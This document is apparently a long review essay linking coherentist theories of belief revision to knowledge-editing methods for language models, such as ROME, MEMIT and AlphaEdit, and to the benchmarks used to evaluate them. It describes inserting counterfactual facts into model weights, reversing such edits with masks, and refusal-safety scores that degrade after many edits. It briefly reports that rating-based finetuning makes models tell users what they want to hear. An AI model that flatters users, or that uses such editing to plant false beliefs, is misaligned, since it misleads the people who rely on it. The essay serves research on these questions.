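*Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* (Thagard, 1997) describes a version of coherentism that gives observation priority from the start. A hypothesis coheres with what it explains and with other hypotheses that help explain the same thing, but less strongly the more assumptions the explanation needs. Similar explanations of similar facts also cohere. Contradictory claims conflict, and so do rival explanations that could in principle both be true, such as a meteorite collision and a fall in sea level as causes of the dinosaurs' extinction. Observation reports are somewhat acceptable on their own, but they can still be rejected if they fit badly with everything else.

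Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, turned this idea into a mathematical problem. The task is to divide a finite set of beliefs, with weighted constraints between some pairs, into an accepted set and a rejected set. A positive constraint is satisfied if both beliefs are in the same set, and a negative constraint if they are in different sets. The coherence W of a division is the total weight of the constraints it satisfies, and the best division has the highest W.

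The baking example has five constraints, with weights chosen for illustration. The target *p* (450°F) has a positive constraint of 2 with each of its supports, *a* (the bakers' practice) and *b* (the misprint). The supports have a positive constraint of 1 with each other. The target has a negative constraint of 4 with its rival *q* (350°F, the correct temperature). The rival *q* has a positive constraint of 3 with observed evidence, such as cakes that came out well at 350°F. For simplicity, the evidence is always accepted.

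| Accepted beliefs | p–a | p–b | a–b | p against q | q–evidence | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, a, b (the false system) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| q, a, b (only p replaced) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| q, b (a given up as well) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| q (the whole system replaced) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

Full correction satisfies every constraint, so it scores highest of the sixteen possible divisions. Correcting the temperature alone scores lower than leaving the false system in place, because it gains 3 from the evidence but loses 4 from the two supports.

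The table also quantifies the isolation objection. Without the evidence, the false system and the fully corrected one would both score 9, because the beliefs about baking fit together equally well in either. Only the link to observation favours the corrected system.

Finding the best division is easy with four beliefs but hard with many. A hundred beliefs can be divided in about 1.27 × 10³⁰ ways, and Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so it almost certainly has no efficient exact solution. They therefore compared several approximate methods. One of these is a greedy search, which repeatedly moves whichever single belief raises W the most and stops when no such move would raise it further.

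If this search starts from the false baking system, it stops at once. Rejecting *p* alone reduces W from 9 to 1, accepting *q* alone reduces it to 8, and rejecting either support reduces it to 6. The false beliefs can therefore hold together without anyone defending them, because every first step towards the truth makes the system less coherent, even though the true system would have a W of 12.

The starting point matters a great deal. Thagard and Verbeurgt started their greedy search from random divisions, and on their test problems it mostly agreed with the other methods. Thagard's program ECHO represents each belief as a unit in a small network, usually starts the units at zero, and lets activation spread from the evidence. In the baking example, the evidence would raise *q*, which would lower *p*, and the fall in *p* would lower *a* and *b*. A network with no prior opinion would therefore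 reach the truth, but a model that someone wants to correct already has the false beliefs.

Suppose an editor replaces *p* with *q* and leaves the rest alone, for a score of 8. The result is unstable because any of three changes would raise the score to 9: giving up *a*, giving up *b*, or replacing *q* with *p* again. Giving up one support leads to giving up the other, which raises the score to 12, while returning to *p* restores the false system. A greedy search that changes one belief per step would give up the supports, because returning to *p* takes two steps and the first doesn't raise the score. Relapse is therefore possible on this account but not inevitable.

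The best division depends on which beliefs can change. It is full correction if *q* is held in place and the others are free, but the false system if *a* and *b* are held in place. A one-fact edit is closer to the second case if nothing prompts the model to revise its beliefs about bakeries and misprints.

The links between the supports also matter. If the constraint between *a* and *b* had a weight of 3 instead of 1, W would be 11 for the false system, 10 for the one-belief correction and 14 for full correction. Giving up one support after the edit would then lower W to 9, and the only single change that would raise it would be the exchange back to *p*. An editor would have to remove both supports together. With the original weights, it helps to remove just one support first. Once *a* is gone, exchanging *p* for *q* raises W from 6 to 9, whereas with both supports present the same exchange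 lowers it from 9 to 8.

These calculations show how a partial correction could fail, but they do not predict what a particular language model will do, because nobody has measured that model's weights for such constraints. The formalism also handles only pairs of beliefs and cannot represent suspended judgement. Quine and Ullian distinguish disbelieving that there are ghosts from having no opinion on whether Boston has an even number of residents called Paul Smith. The goal of unlearning is to have no opinion, but the nearest equivalent here is to reject both temperatures while keeping the supports, which scores 1 and represents ignorance as denial of both. *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence* argues that using the theory to explain how people reason involves conceptual confusions.

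### Beliefs that support each other in a circle

Suppose the model has given up its belief about professional bakeries, but still believes in 450°F because of the misprint and in the misprint because of 450°F. Theories of belief change differ on whether it should keep these two beliefs.

Foundations theories require every belief to rest on reasons that eventually reach something outside the circle, so both beliefs should go. The computer scientist Jon Doyle built this principle into a program called a truth maintenance system, published in 1979. For each belief, the program stores justifications, which record the other beliefs it depends on. It labels a belief "in" if it has a valid justification and "out" if it has none. When a belief goes out, the program checks whether each belief that depended on it has another justification, ignoring any that leads back to the belief being checked. In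 the baking example, the beliefs about the temperature and the misprint would go out together. Almeida and Casals cite Doyle's work for the need to find beliefs that have lost their support and update the beliefs connected to them.

In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman argued that people do not and should not work this way, because they rarely keep track of their reasons. In an example from Quine and Ullian, Emily knows her own name but can't remember the evidence for it. A strict foundations theory would require her to give up much of what she knows. Under Harman's coherence theory, people may keep a belief until they have a positive reason to doubt it, such as learning that their original reasons for it were bad. Having no reason on record is not grounds for doubt, so the two baking beliefs may stay.

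Peter Gärdenfors placed AGM theory on the coherence side because a belief set contains no record of which beliefs are reasons for which. He argued that entrenchment can partly replace such records. As the baking example showed, contraction can remove a target belief's supports along with it, but only if the entrenchment order ranks those supports suitably.

A language model stores no justifications in Doyle's sense. Training adjusts the weights without recording which documents led to a belief or which other beliefs it rests on. This makes a model more like Harman's forgetful believer, and removing a belief's support may not remove the belief. An editor could try to build the missing records by asking the model for its reasons. But Herrmann and Levinstein cite evidence that it is easy to produce justifications for a model's decisions that do not match how the model works, so an editor who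 relied on those justifications might remove the wrong supports.

### Whether coherence norms apply to language models

Both kinds of theory concern what a believer ought to do. *Are language models rational?* examines whether such norms apply to language models. It distinguishes being irrational, like a person with contradictory beliefs, from being arational, like a toaster, which has no beliefs. If a model is arational, it violates no norm when it answers 350°F and still calls that figure a misprint, and an editor can at most complain that the product is inconvenient.

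On the paper's account, a state is a belief only if it is supposed to be true. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. The internal states of a model that has only been pretrained are supposed to help predict text. Even if the model has built up a picture of the world, that picture only has to improve the predictions, and a false but simpler picture might do so. On this view, such a model has no beliefs. But when people reward truthful answers during finetuning, training selects internal states partly for truthfulness, and these states can become beliefs to which coherence norms apply.

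Herrmann and Levinstein distinguish what a system was trained to do from how it does it. This counts against the first half of the argument, because a model may track the truth as a means of predicting text. The second half is also open to doubt, because people who rate answers can only reward what seems true to them. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that finetuning on these ratings makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. If the raters believed the misprint story, their ratings would strengthen it in the model.

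Even with a norm, an editor could not predict what the model will do. To make that prediction, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for an internal representation of truth, something like a tag that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses when generating text. Researchers look for such tags with probes, which are small separate programs that take the model's internal activity as input, but not the prompt. If a single tag governed every use of the claim about 450°F, changing it might correct the belief everywhere. Herrmann and Levinstein think the probes they examined failed because they targeted the wrong thing.

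They also doubt that behaviour alone can reveal a model's beliefs, partly because a model cannot collect its winnings from a bet. Smolin and Wilder's later results weaken that doubt, at least for situations described in a prompt.

### One believer or many speakers

Hase and colleagues suggest that a model may simulate many agents, which raises a more serious difficulty for coherentism. The training text includes writing by people who believe that cakes bake at 450°F and by people who believe they bake at 350°F, and a model that predicts both has to represent both beliefs. Each speaker's beliefs might be coherent while the model as a whole has no single web of beliefs. An inconsistency between *q* and *b* would then be no more troubling than a disagreement between two columnists in the same newspaper, and there would be no pressure to resolve it in either direction.

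One reply is that people also contradict themselves and still have beliefs. Quine and Ullian attribute this to inconsistencies that people have not noticed. But people who notice a contradiction can no longer believe both sides of it, whereas a simulator could go on producing both speakers accurately. A better reply is that finetuning favours one speaker, the assistant that most users meet, and it makes sense to ask whether that assistant's answers form a coherent system. Experiments can address this question. Slocum and colleagues' test with pretending models helps to separate playing a part from believing, and other researchers measure whether a model's answers to neighbouring questions agree.

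Where the objection does hold, it makes correction harder in a different way. An editor could replace the assistant's whole system of beliefs about baking but leave another speaker's system unchanged. A prompt written in the style of someone who bakes at 450°F might then bring back the temperature along with the supporting beliefs about the bakeries and the misprint.

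## How single-fact editing works and what it leaves in the weights

Coherentism leaves open whether a language model has a single web of beliefs. The most widely used editing methods are based on the simpler assumption that the model stores each fact in a particular place, where an editor can change it without changing the others. These locate-and-edit methods first find the layers that matter most for recalling facts, then directly calculate a change to the weights in those layers, without retraining the model.

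### Where a model recalls a fact

The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts with a subject, a relation and an object (such as Space Needle, located in, Seattle), they ran each prompt three times. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the subject, which tended to make the correct answer less likely. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the normal run, and measured how much of the answer's probability returned.

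Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came through the small neural networks that process each position separately, and much less came through attention. Meng and colleagues inferred that these networks, in the middle layers, retrieve the information the model has stored about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

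Each of these small networks has two weight matrices. The first produces a list of numbers called a key, which represents the subject. The second, W, turns the key k into another list, the value v = Wk, which later layers use to produce the answer. So W works like a memory in which subjects are the keys and their properties are the values. All the pairs share the same weights rather than being stored separately.

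### ROME's update, with a small example

To edit a fact, ROME first computes the subject's key, averaged over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. It then searches for a value that makes the model give the new object, while keeping its completions of "[subject] is a" roughly as they were. Finally it changes W so that the key produces the new value exactly and other pairs change as little as possible:

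W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here v − Wk is the difference between the new value and the old one. The columns of K are the keys already in the memory, and C = KKᵀ describes the directions most common among those keys. Nobody has a list of a model's keys, so ROME estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The added matrix has rank one, so for any input key it adds some multiple of the same difference, v − Wk, to the output.

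A memory whose keys and values have two numbers each can show how this works. In this example, the first number of a value pushes the model towards answering 450°F and the second towards 350°F. The key for cakes is (1, 0), the key for pizza is (0.6, 0.8), and W has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0). Multiplying each row by a key, number by number, and adding up the products gives the value (1, 0) for both foods. The model's answer for both is therefore 450°F, which is right for pizza but wrong for cakes. The edit should give cakes the value (0, 1), so the difference from the current value is (−1, 1).

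Without C in the formula, the update would not account for pizza and would add (−1, 1) times the first number of the incoming key. Pizza's key has 0.6 in that position, so its value would shift by 60 per cent of (−1, 1). If C includes both keys, C⁻¹k is (1, −0.75), and the update multiplies (−1, 1) by the first number minus three quarters of the second. For pizza this is 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0, so its value stays the same.

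| | Value for cakes | Value for pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Edit without C | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| Edit with C | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The calculation uses only keys and values, not the reasons behind a belief, so the misprint story and the belief about professional bakeries affect it only if their keys happen to overlap with the key for cakes.

### Many edits at once: MEMIT, AlphaEdit and learned editors

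ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. Its update to a layer is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₁ holds the keys of all the facts to edit, R holds the differences between their new and old values, and C₀ plays the part of C, multiplied by a weight that sets how strongly to protect old knowledge. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in the model GPT-J. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies the main difference in the mathematics: ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT accepts the best compromise between new and old facts.

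Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to avoid the compromise. Their method passes each update through a matrix P that removes any part acting on the keys of facts to be preserved. If K₀ holds those keys, then ΔPK₀ = 0, and so (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀: the layer returns the same values for them as before. The update becomes

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, which the method tries to protect as well, and the identity matrix I keeps the update small. In the two-number memory, the only direction that leaves pizza alone is (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to pizza's key, and the edit has to follow it. If bread, with the key (0, 1), needed protection too, no direction would remain and the belief about cakes could not change at all.

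A real layer has thousands of dimensions, but it also stores many facts. Fang and colleagues use 100,000 facts from Wikipedia to represent everything the model knows, and they treat a direction as free if the sampled keys have almost no component along it (an eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ no higher than 0.01). The guarantee is therefore approximate, and it covers a belief outside the sample only to the extent that its key resembles the sampled keys.

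Other editors are trained beforehand on example edits. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) introduced MEND, which starts from the weight change that one step of finetuning on the new fact would make. Small additional networks, trained on the example edits, turn this into a more targeted change. According to *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023), MEND gradually stops working as repeated edits move the weights away from those it was trained on, while a successor called MALMEN can edit thousands of facts together. *PropMEND* (2025) builds on MEND with a different training objective.

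### Efficacy, generality and locality

Researchers usually judge an edit by three scores. Efficacy is how often the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generality is how often it does so when the prompt is reworded. Locality is how often its answers stay the same on questions the edit should not affect. For example, after an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport to baseball, the model should still connect Magic Johnson with basketball.

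The usual test set is CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built from 21,919 false statements to insert in place of true ones. An edit counts as effective if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the model would say neither. The locality questions are about similar subjects for which the old answer is true. Meng and colleagues tested ROME with 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL. It scored 100 per cent on efficacy, 96.4 on generality and 75.4 on locality, close to the unedited model's locality score of 78.1. Ordinary finetuning matched ROME's efficacy but scored only 40.4 on locality. MEND scored 65.4 on generality and 37.9 on locality.

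None of these scores covers the AGM requirement that the old belief no longer follow from the others. Separate benchmarks test whether a fact's consequences change when the fact is edited. An edit may not even change the reverse of the edited statement. Meng and colleagues report that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

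The ROME paper also includes an example of an edit that created new errors. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that Curie had worked with the surgeon Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine. This suggests that the edit generalized, but it also means that a model can invent supporting details for whatever an editor inserts. Those details may be false even if the inserted belief is true.

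### Does an edit overwrite the old fact?

An edit can have a high efficacy score whether the old fact is gone or is still in the weights but overridden by something stronger. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to distinguish these cases. They made thousands of CounterFact edits with ROME and MEMIT, then trained a binary mask that sets some of the edited weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. They used the same mask for all the edits in a training set, although each edit had its own edited matrix. The training rewarded masks that made the old answer more probable than the new one, removed few weights, and kept the model's output close to the original.

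They then applied the mask to 1,700 single ROME edits and a batch of 1,000 MEMIT edits, none of which they had used to train it.

| Method and model | Weights removed from the layer | Unseen edits reversed | Same top prediction as the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen-2.5 | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
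| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen-2.5 | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The mask still reversed 77 per cent of ROME edits on GPT-2 XL and 59 per cent on LLaMA-3.2 when the edits involved kinds of relation that were not in the training set. When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent.

Holmov and colleagues also traced how edits take effect. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer pushed towards the new answer about 35 times as strongly as it normally pushes towards a true one. Attention in later layers picked up this signal, while the small networks in those layers worked much as before. The mask removed the surge in attention. They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact rather than overwrite it.

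The reversals are good evidence that the old fact survives somewhere in the model. A single mask cannot contain the answers to 1,700 questions it never trained on, so the information must come from the remaining weights, though not necessarily from the edited layer. ROME's formula replaces the value that this layer returns for the subject's key, but it doesn't change the other layers, which may hold enough information to supply the old answer once the new signal weakens. The data therefore fit the explanation that the edit overwrote the fact in one layer and left it in others as well as they fit the explanation that the edit suppressed it.

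The criterion for reversal is also easy to meet, because an edit counts as reversed if the old answer becomes more probable than the new one, however improbable both are. The last column of the table only partly addresses this problem. On LLaMA-3.2, the unedited model gave the true answer an average probability of only about 2 in 100,000, so its top prediction was almost certainly some other word. Matching that prediction shows that the model's original behaviour has returned, but not that it recalls the fact.

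The evidence for a shared mechanism is a little weaker than the evidence that old facts survive. Zeroing the 30 per cent of weights that an edit changed most also reversed over 90 per cent of edits, so there is evidently more than one easy way to break an edit, and not all of them require a trained mask. Still, the mask needed far fewer weights, and most of them were not the ones that had changed most. This suggests that different edits depend on some of the same positions, although 38 per cent of edits succeeded without those positions, so they are not strictly necessary.

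Holmov and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit or MEND, and their edits replaced true facts with false ones. A fact that appears in thousands of documents may be harder to overwrite than a false belief from a few, so the result may not carry over to correcting false beliefs. If it does, correcting the cake temperature with ROME would leave 450°F in the weights along with the beliefs that support it, and the model would not have to infer the old temperature again. Using a mask requires access to the weights, but researchers have also found prompts that bring back old answers.

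### Does the model believe the new fact?

The new answer may also be shallow. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that editing resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone makes a tiny change to an input to force a program to produce a chosen output. Both look for the easiest way to get that output, which may have little to do with meaning. They tested nine locate-and-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on two chat models, with 2,000 edits for each data set.

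The first test used models edited with a false statement, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" (it was French), and had them complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". With CounterFact edits made to Llama-3 using MEMIT, the new answer appeared in 98.2 per cent of ordinary completions and 69.4 per cent of negated ones. With AlphaEdit, the figures were 95.6 and 73.1 per cent. When the negated statement was edited in instead, the ordinary question also produced "English" most of the time.

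ROME's account of recall suggests a reason. These methods attach the edit to the end of the subject's name, and a language model processes text from left to right, so the key at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows. The edited layer therefore produces the same output at that point in both cases, and later layers would have to use the negation to reverse its effect.

Liu and colleagues overstate their results when they write that every method collapses on all four of their data sets. On one set, Wiki-Counterfact, the edited Llama-3 completed negated prompts with the new answer only 4 to 8 per cent of the time. The negation test also needs a comparison with facts the model learned in ordinary training, because a sentence that begins "her mother language is not" often names a language that someone might have expected.

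In their second, more informative test, they had the model judge whether the edited statement was true or false. With MEMIT on Qwen2.5, the model gave the new answer to 93.4 per cent of the CounterFact prompts but judged only 37.3 per cent of the same statements true. With AlphaEdit, the figures were 86.0 and 31.2 per cent. Such an edited model would complete "Cakes should be baked at" with 350°F but, more often than not, reject the statement that cakes should be baked at 350°F. By the behavioural definition of belief, most of these edits did not change what the model believed.

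### Editing every member of a false system

If correcting the target leaves its supports in place, an editor could try to correct the supports too. In the baking example, this would take three edits, one each for the temperature, the bakeries' practice and the misprint. But some beliefs in a system don't fit the editing format. "If professional bakeries bake at 450°F, cakes should be baked at 450°F" has no natural subject, relation and object, and Meng and colleagues did not investigate this kind of logical knowledge.

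A more serious problem arises when several beliefs share a subject, as those in a false system often do. ROME and MEMIT compute the key from the subject alone, so two facts about the moon landings have nearly the same key. No matrix can return different values for identical keys. If the edits are made one after the other, the second value replaces the first, and ROME's calculation doesn't require the new value to preserve the earlier edit. If they are made in one batch, the closest fit lies between the two values.

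Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, found this effect in practice. They built a benchmark of 4,503 subjects with an average of 4.9 facts each and compared edits about one subject with the same number of edits about different subjects. ROME, MEMIT and the related method PMET did much worse when the subject was the same, and later edits damaged earlier ones. With MEMIT on GPT-J, pairs of edits about the same subject had keys with a similarity close to 1, the maximum, and the first edit in such a pair succeeded much less often. Sharing a subject hardly affected finetuning and MEND, but these methods were less effective to begin with.

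An editor can avoid some of this interference by choosing different subjects, such as the photographs, the astronauts and the space agency. But different subjects can interfere too. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what a series of ROME-style edits does to any other fact j in the memory. Its value changes by

Σᵢ overlap(i, j) × (vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ), where overlap(i, j) = (C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀkⱼ / ((C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀkᵢ)

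Each edit i thus passes a fraction of its change on to another fact, and the overlap between the two facts' keys determines that fraction. For pizza, the fraction was 0.6 in the edit that ignored C and 0 once C included both keys. Editing would cause no loss only if the overlap were zero for every pair of facts.

This is impossible if a layer holds more facts than it has dimensions, a condition called superposition. The small memory, for example, has only two dimensions, so the keys for cakes, pizza and bread cannot all be independent. With bread's key (0, 1) included in C, the best available edit to cakes moves pizza 37 per cent of the way towards the new temperature and moves bread 29 per cent in the opposite direction.

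Hu and colleagues measured the overlaps among 128 subjects and found nonzero overlaps in every layer of every model they examined. In the first layer of GPT-J, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky overlapped completely, so an edit there that changed one man's native language to French would also change the other's. Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 also overlapped completely.

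The argument rules out perfect editing, a very strict standard. Most of the overlaps were close to zero, and they were smaller in larger models. Some were positive and others negative, so the effects of many edits can partly cancel. AlphaEdit does not use ROME's direction for its updates, although the same shortage of room limits the directions that stored facts leave free. Experiments are needed to determine how much damage a series of edits does.

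### Damage from many successive edits

In an early experiment, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues used ROME to make 10,000 edits to GPT-J, one after another, from the question-answering set zsRE. Only 21.0 per cent of the edits held at the end, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0 to 0.9 per cent. When MEMIT made all the edits in one batch, 96.7 per cent held and unrelated accuracy was almost unchanged. The edits inserted correct facts, so ROME's failure did not depend on inserting false ones.

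MEMIT also had trouble when edits were made one at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes a slow loss of earlier edits and neighbouring facts, followed by a sudden collapse. MEMIT lost about a third as many earlier edits as ROME. A single edit can sometimes wreck a model. One of Holmov and colleagues' ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from about 18 to more than 21 million.

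AlphaEdit was a large improvement. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3 in batches of 100, and measured all the methods at the end:

| Method | Efficacy | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| MEND | 63.2 | 61.2 | 45.4 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

Efficacy here compares two answers, so random choice would score about 50, and the older methods scored not far above that. AlphaEdit also kept the model's scores on six general language tasks stable through 3,000 edits. But its locality fell by more than 20 points, even though AlphaEdit is designed to leave other facts unchanged. CounterFact's locality questions concern similar subjects, whose keys are most likely to overlap with the edited ones.

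Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these scores and then made more edits. After 5,000 edits, efficacy had fallen to 48 or 49 per cent in all four models they tested, which is no better than chance. After 10,000, it remained at that level in GPT2-XL and Llama-3.2 but had risen to 69.4 per cent in Llama-3 and 97.8 per cent in GPT-J. They suggest that the edits may use up the free directions. That would explain the fall but not GPT-J's recovery, and they leave open whether the recovery is real or a measurement error.

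The models' general abilities also declined, most clearly in Llama-3, the most capable of the four. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped from about 0.6 to near 0.1 after 10,000 edits. Its score on a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones fell sharply after about 5,000 edits. Even at 2,000 edits, the models often produced incoherent text, although Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this.

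How well the method works also depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-3B, AlphaEdit reached an efficacy of 99.8 per cent and lost only 4 points of locality. On Phi-3 and Gemma-2 it failed, with efficacies of 48.9 and 45.3 per cent, probably because its calculations do not account for how these models arrange their layers.

A false belief system with a few dozen members would need far fewer than 2,000 edits, so the collapse caused by too many edits need not stop someone using AlphaEdit on a suitable model. But these tests are weak evidence of how well AlphaEdit would work on connected beliefs. CounterFact averages only 1.1 facts per subject, as Duan and colleagues point out, so even thousands of its edits rarely involve the same subject twice. AlphaEdit also does poorly at installing accounts with many parts.

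## Whether an edit changes what follows from it

An editor who corrects the cake temperature also needs the model to write 350°F into an oven's code and to stop planning kitchens for 450°F. The usual scores for efficacy, generality and locality don't measure these ripple effects. In 2023 two groups published benchmarks that do. The models they tested are now old, but researchers still use both benchmarks.

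### Six tests around one edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) treats a model's knowledge as a network of facts. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, contains six kinds of question about facts connected to the edited one. In the paper's running example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | What it checks | Example |
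|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow by a rule about the relation | Carminowe's sibling is Prince. |
| Compositionality I | The edited fact combined with a fact about its new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's. |
| Compositionality II | The edited fact combined with a fact that leads to its subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe. |
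| Subject aliasing | The same fact under another name | Prince Roger Nelson's siblings include Carminowe. |
| Preservation | Other correct answers to the same question | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling. |
| Relation specificity | Facts about the subject that the edit should not affect | Prince's mother is the same. |

The benchmark has 4,000 edits by the paper's breakdown, although its abstract gives 5,000. Half are facts that had recently been added to Wikidata, a public database. The rest are false statements, 1,000 about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions. Cohen and colleagues applied ROME, MEMIT and MEND to GPT-2 XL, and some of these methods to larger models of up to 20 billion parameters. They counted only edits that had worked, and only questions about facts the model could state correctly before the edit. Even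 so, average accuracy on these questions ranged from 38 to 66 per cent.

These averages overstate how well the editors change consequences, because they include aliasing, on which every score was at least 86.8 per cent. On GPT-2, accuracy on logical generalization was 26.5 per cent with ROME, 29.0 with MEMIT and 39.1 with MEND. On the two kinds of composition, ROME and MEMIT scored between 35 and 39 per cent, and MEND below 20.

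When ROME was used to edit GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalization was 53.8 per cent for random subjects but only 5.5 per cent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that more facts depend on an edit to a popular subject. If they are right, the central belief of a false system would be among the hardest to edit properly. The comparison is loose, though, because before editing, GPT-J could answer about three quarters of the questions about popular subjects but only a third of those about random ones.

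They also compared the editors with a method that leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence that begins "Imagine that". This method scored more than 10 points higher than ROME on GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher on LLaMA. LLaMA could evidently draw many of these conclusions when the new fact was in the prompt, so much of the failure comes from how ROME supplies that fact. But a prompt doesn't remove the old belief, which is still there in the next conversation.

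### Recalling an edit and reasoning from it

The other benchmark, *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), uses multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine several facts. Answering "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?", for example, requires knowledge of who holds the office and whom that person married. If an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak, the answer should change from Carrie Johnson to Sunak's wife. The benchmark has 9,218 such questions, built from chains of two to four facts with up to four false edits in each chain, and the experiments used 3,000 of them. It includes only chains whose unedited facts GPT-J could recall, so missing knowledge cannot explain the failures. The table gives the results for GPT-J in per cent.

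| Method | Edits recalled | Multi-hop questions answered | Answered with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model (old answers) | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

GPT-J was already poor at these questions, and editing removed most of the ability it had. The gap between recall and reasoning also appeared when the edits were true. A second set of 1,868 questions tests this, and it bears more directly on correcting false beliefs because its edits replace outdated answers with true ones. After editing with ROME or MEMIT, the model recalled every edit but answered only 0.3 per cent of the multi-hop questions directly, compared with 34.3 per cent before editing.

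Written reasoning helps because it splits a hard question into several easier ones, and an edit can supply the answer to one of them. In models edited with MEND, it raised accuracy on the true updates from 16.0 to 38.2 per cent. Zhong and colleagues extended this approach with MeLLo, which stores edits in a separate list, has an unedited model answer one step at a time, and checks each step against the list. With GPT-J, MeLLo correctly answered 38.9 per cent of the questions that involved false edits. Accuracy fell to 14.2 per cent when the list held the edits for all 3,000 questions at once.

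The order of a model's layers may explain why direct answers fail so often. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited GPT-J with ROME and asked it two-step questions, such as which country contains the world's tallest building. The model has to identify the building in its earlier layers before later ones can retrieve its location. If ROME writes the new location into an early layer, the model may not identify the building until after that layer has run, a problem He and colleagues call "hopping too late". With the edit in layer 5, the model answered 28.3 per cent of questions correctly when the edit concerned the first step, but 3.9 per cent when it concerned the second. With the edit in layer 20, the figures were 3.3 and 10.0 per cent.

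They then wrote the same edit into six layers, which raised average accuracy from 16.1 to 31.6 per cent. The gain came entirely from edits to the second step. But locality on CounterFact fell from 76.3 to 17.0, and the model's text became repetitive.

Newer editors, tested on newer models, still mostly fail to change what follows from an edit. *EchoEdit*, a 2026 conference paper by Shi, Huang and colleagues, tested several methods on Llama-3.1-8B. On the false edits in MQuAKE, MEMIT scored 7.1 per cent and AlphaEdit 7.4. On the true updates, they scored 45.3 and 43.6 per cent. Both scored between 8 and 10 per cent on RippleEdits, though these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier averages, which left out failed edits. AlphaEdit's protection against interference, which is very useful when there are thousands of edits, made almost no difference to the scores on consequences.

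Shi and colleagues' method, EchoEdit, did far better, scoring 68.6 per cent on the false edits, 89.4 per cent on the true updates and about 53 per cent on RippleEdits. It builds a graph of facts that an edit might affect, drawing partly on an outside database, then updates the graph and guides the model through it step by step. Without the graph, accuracy on the false edits fell to 32.8 per cent. Most of the success therefore comes from records kept outside the weights, much like the justifications in Doyle's truth maintenance system.

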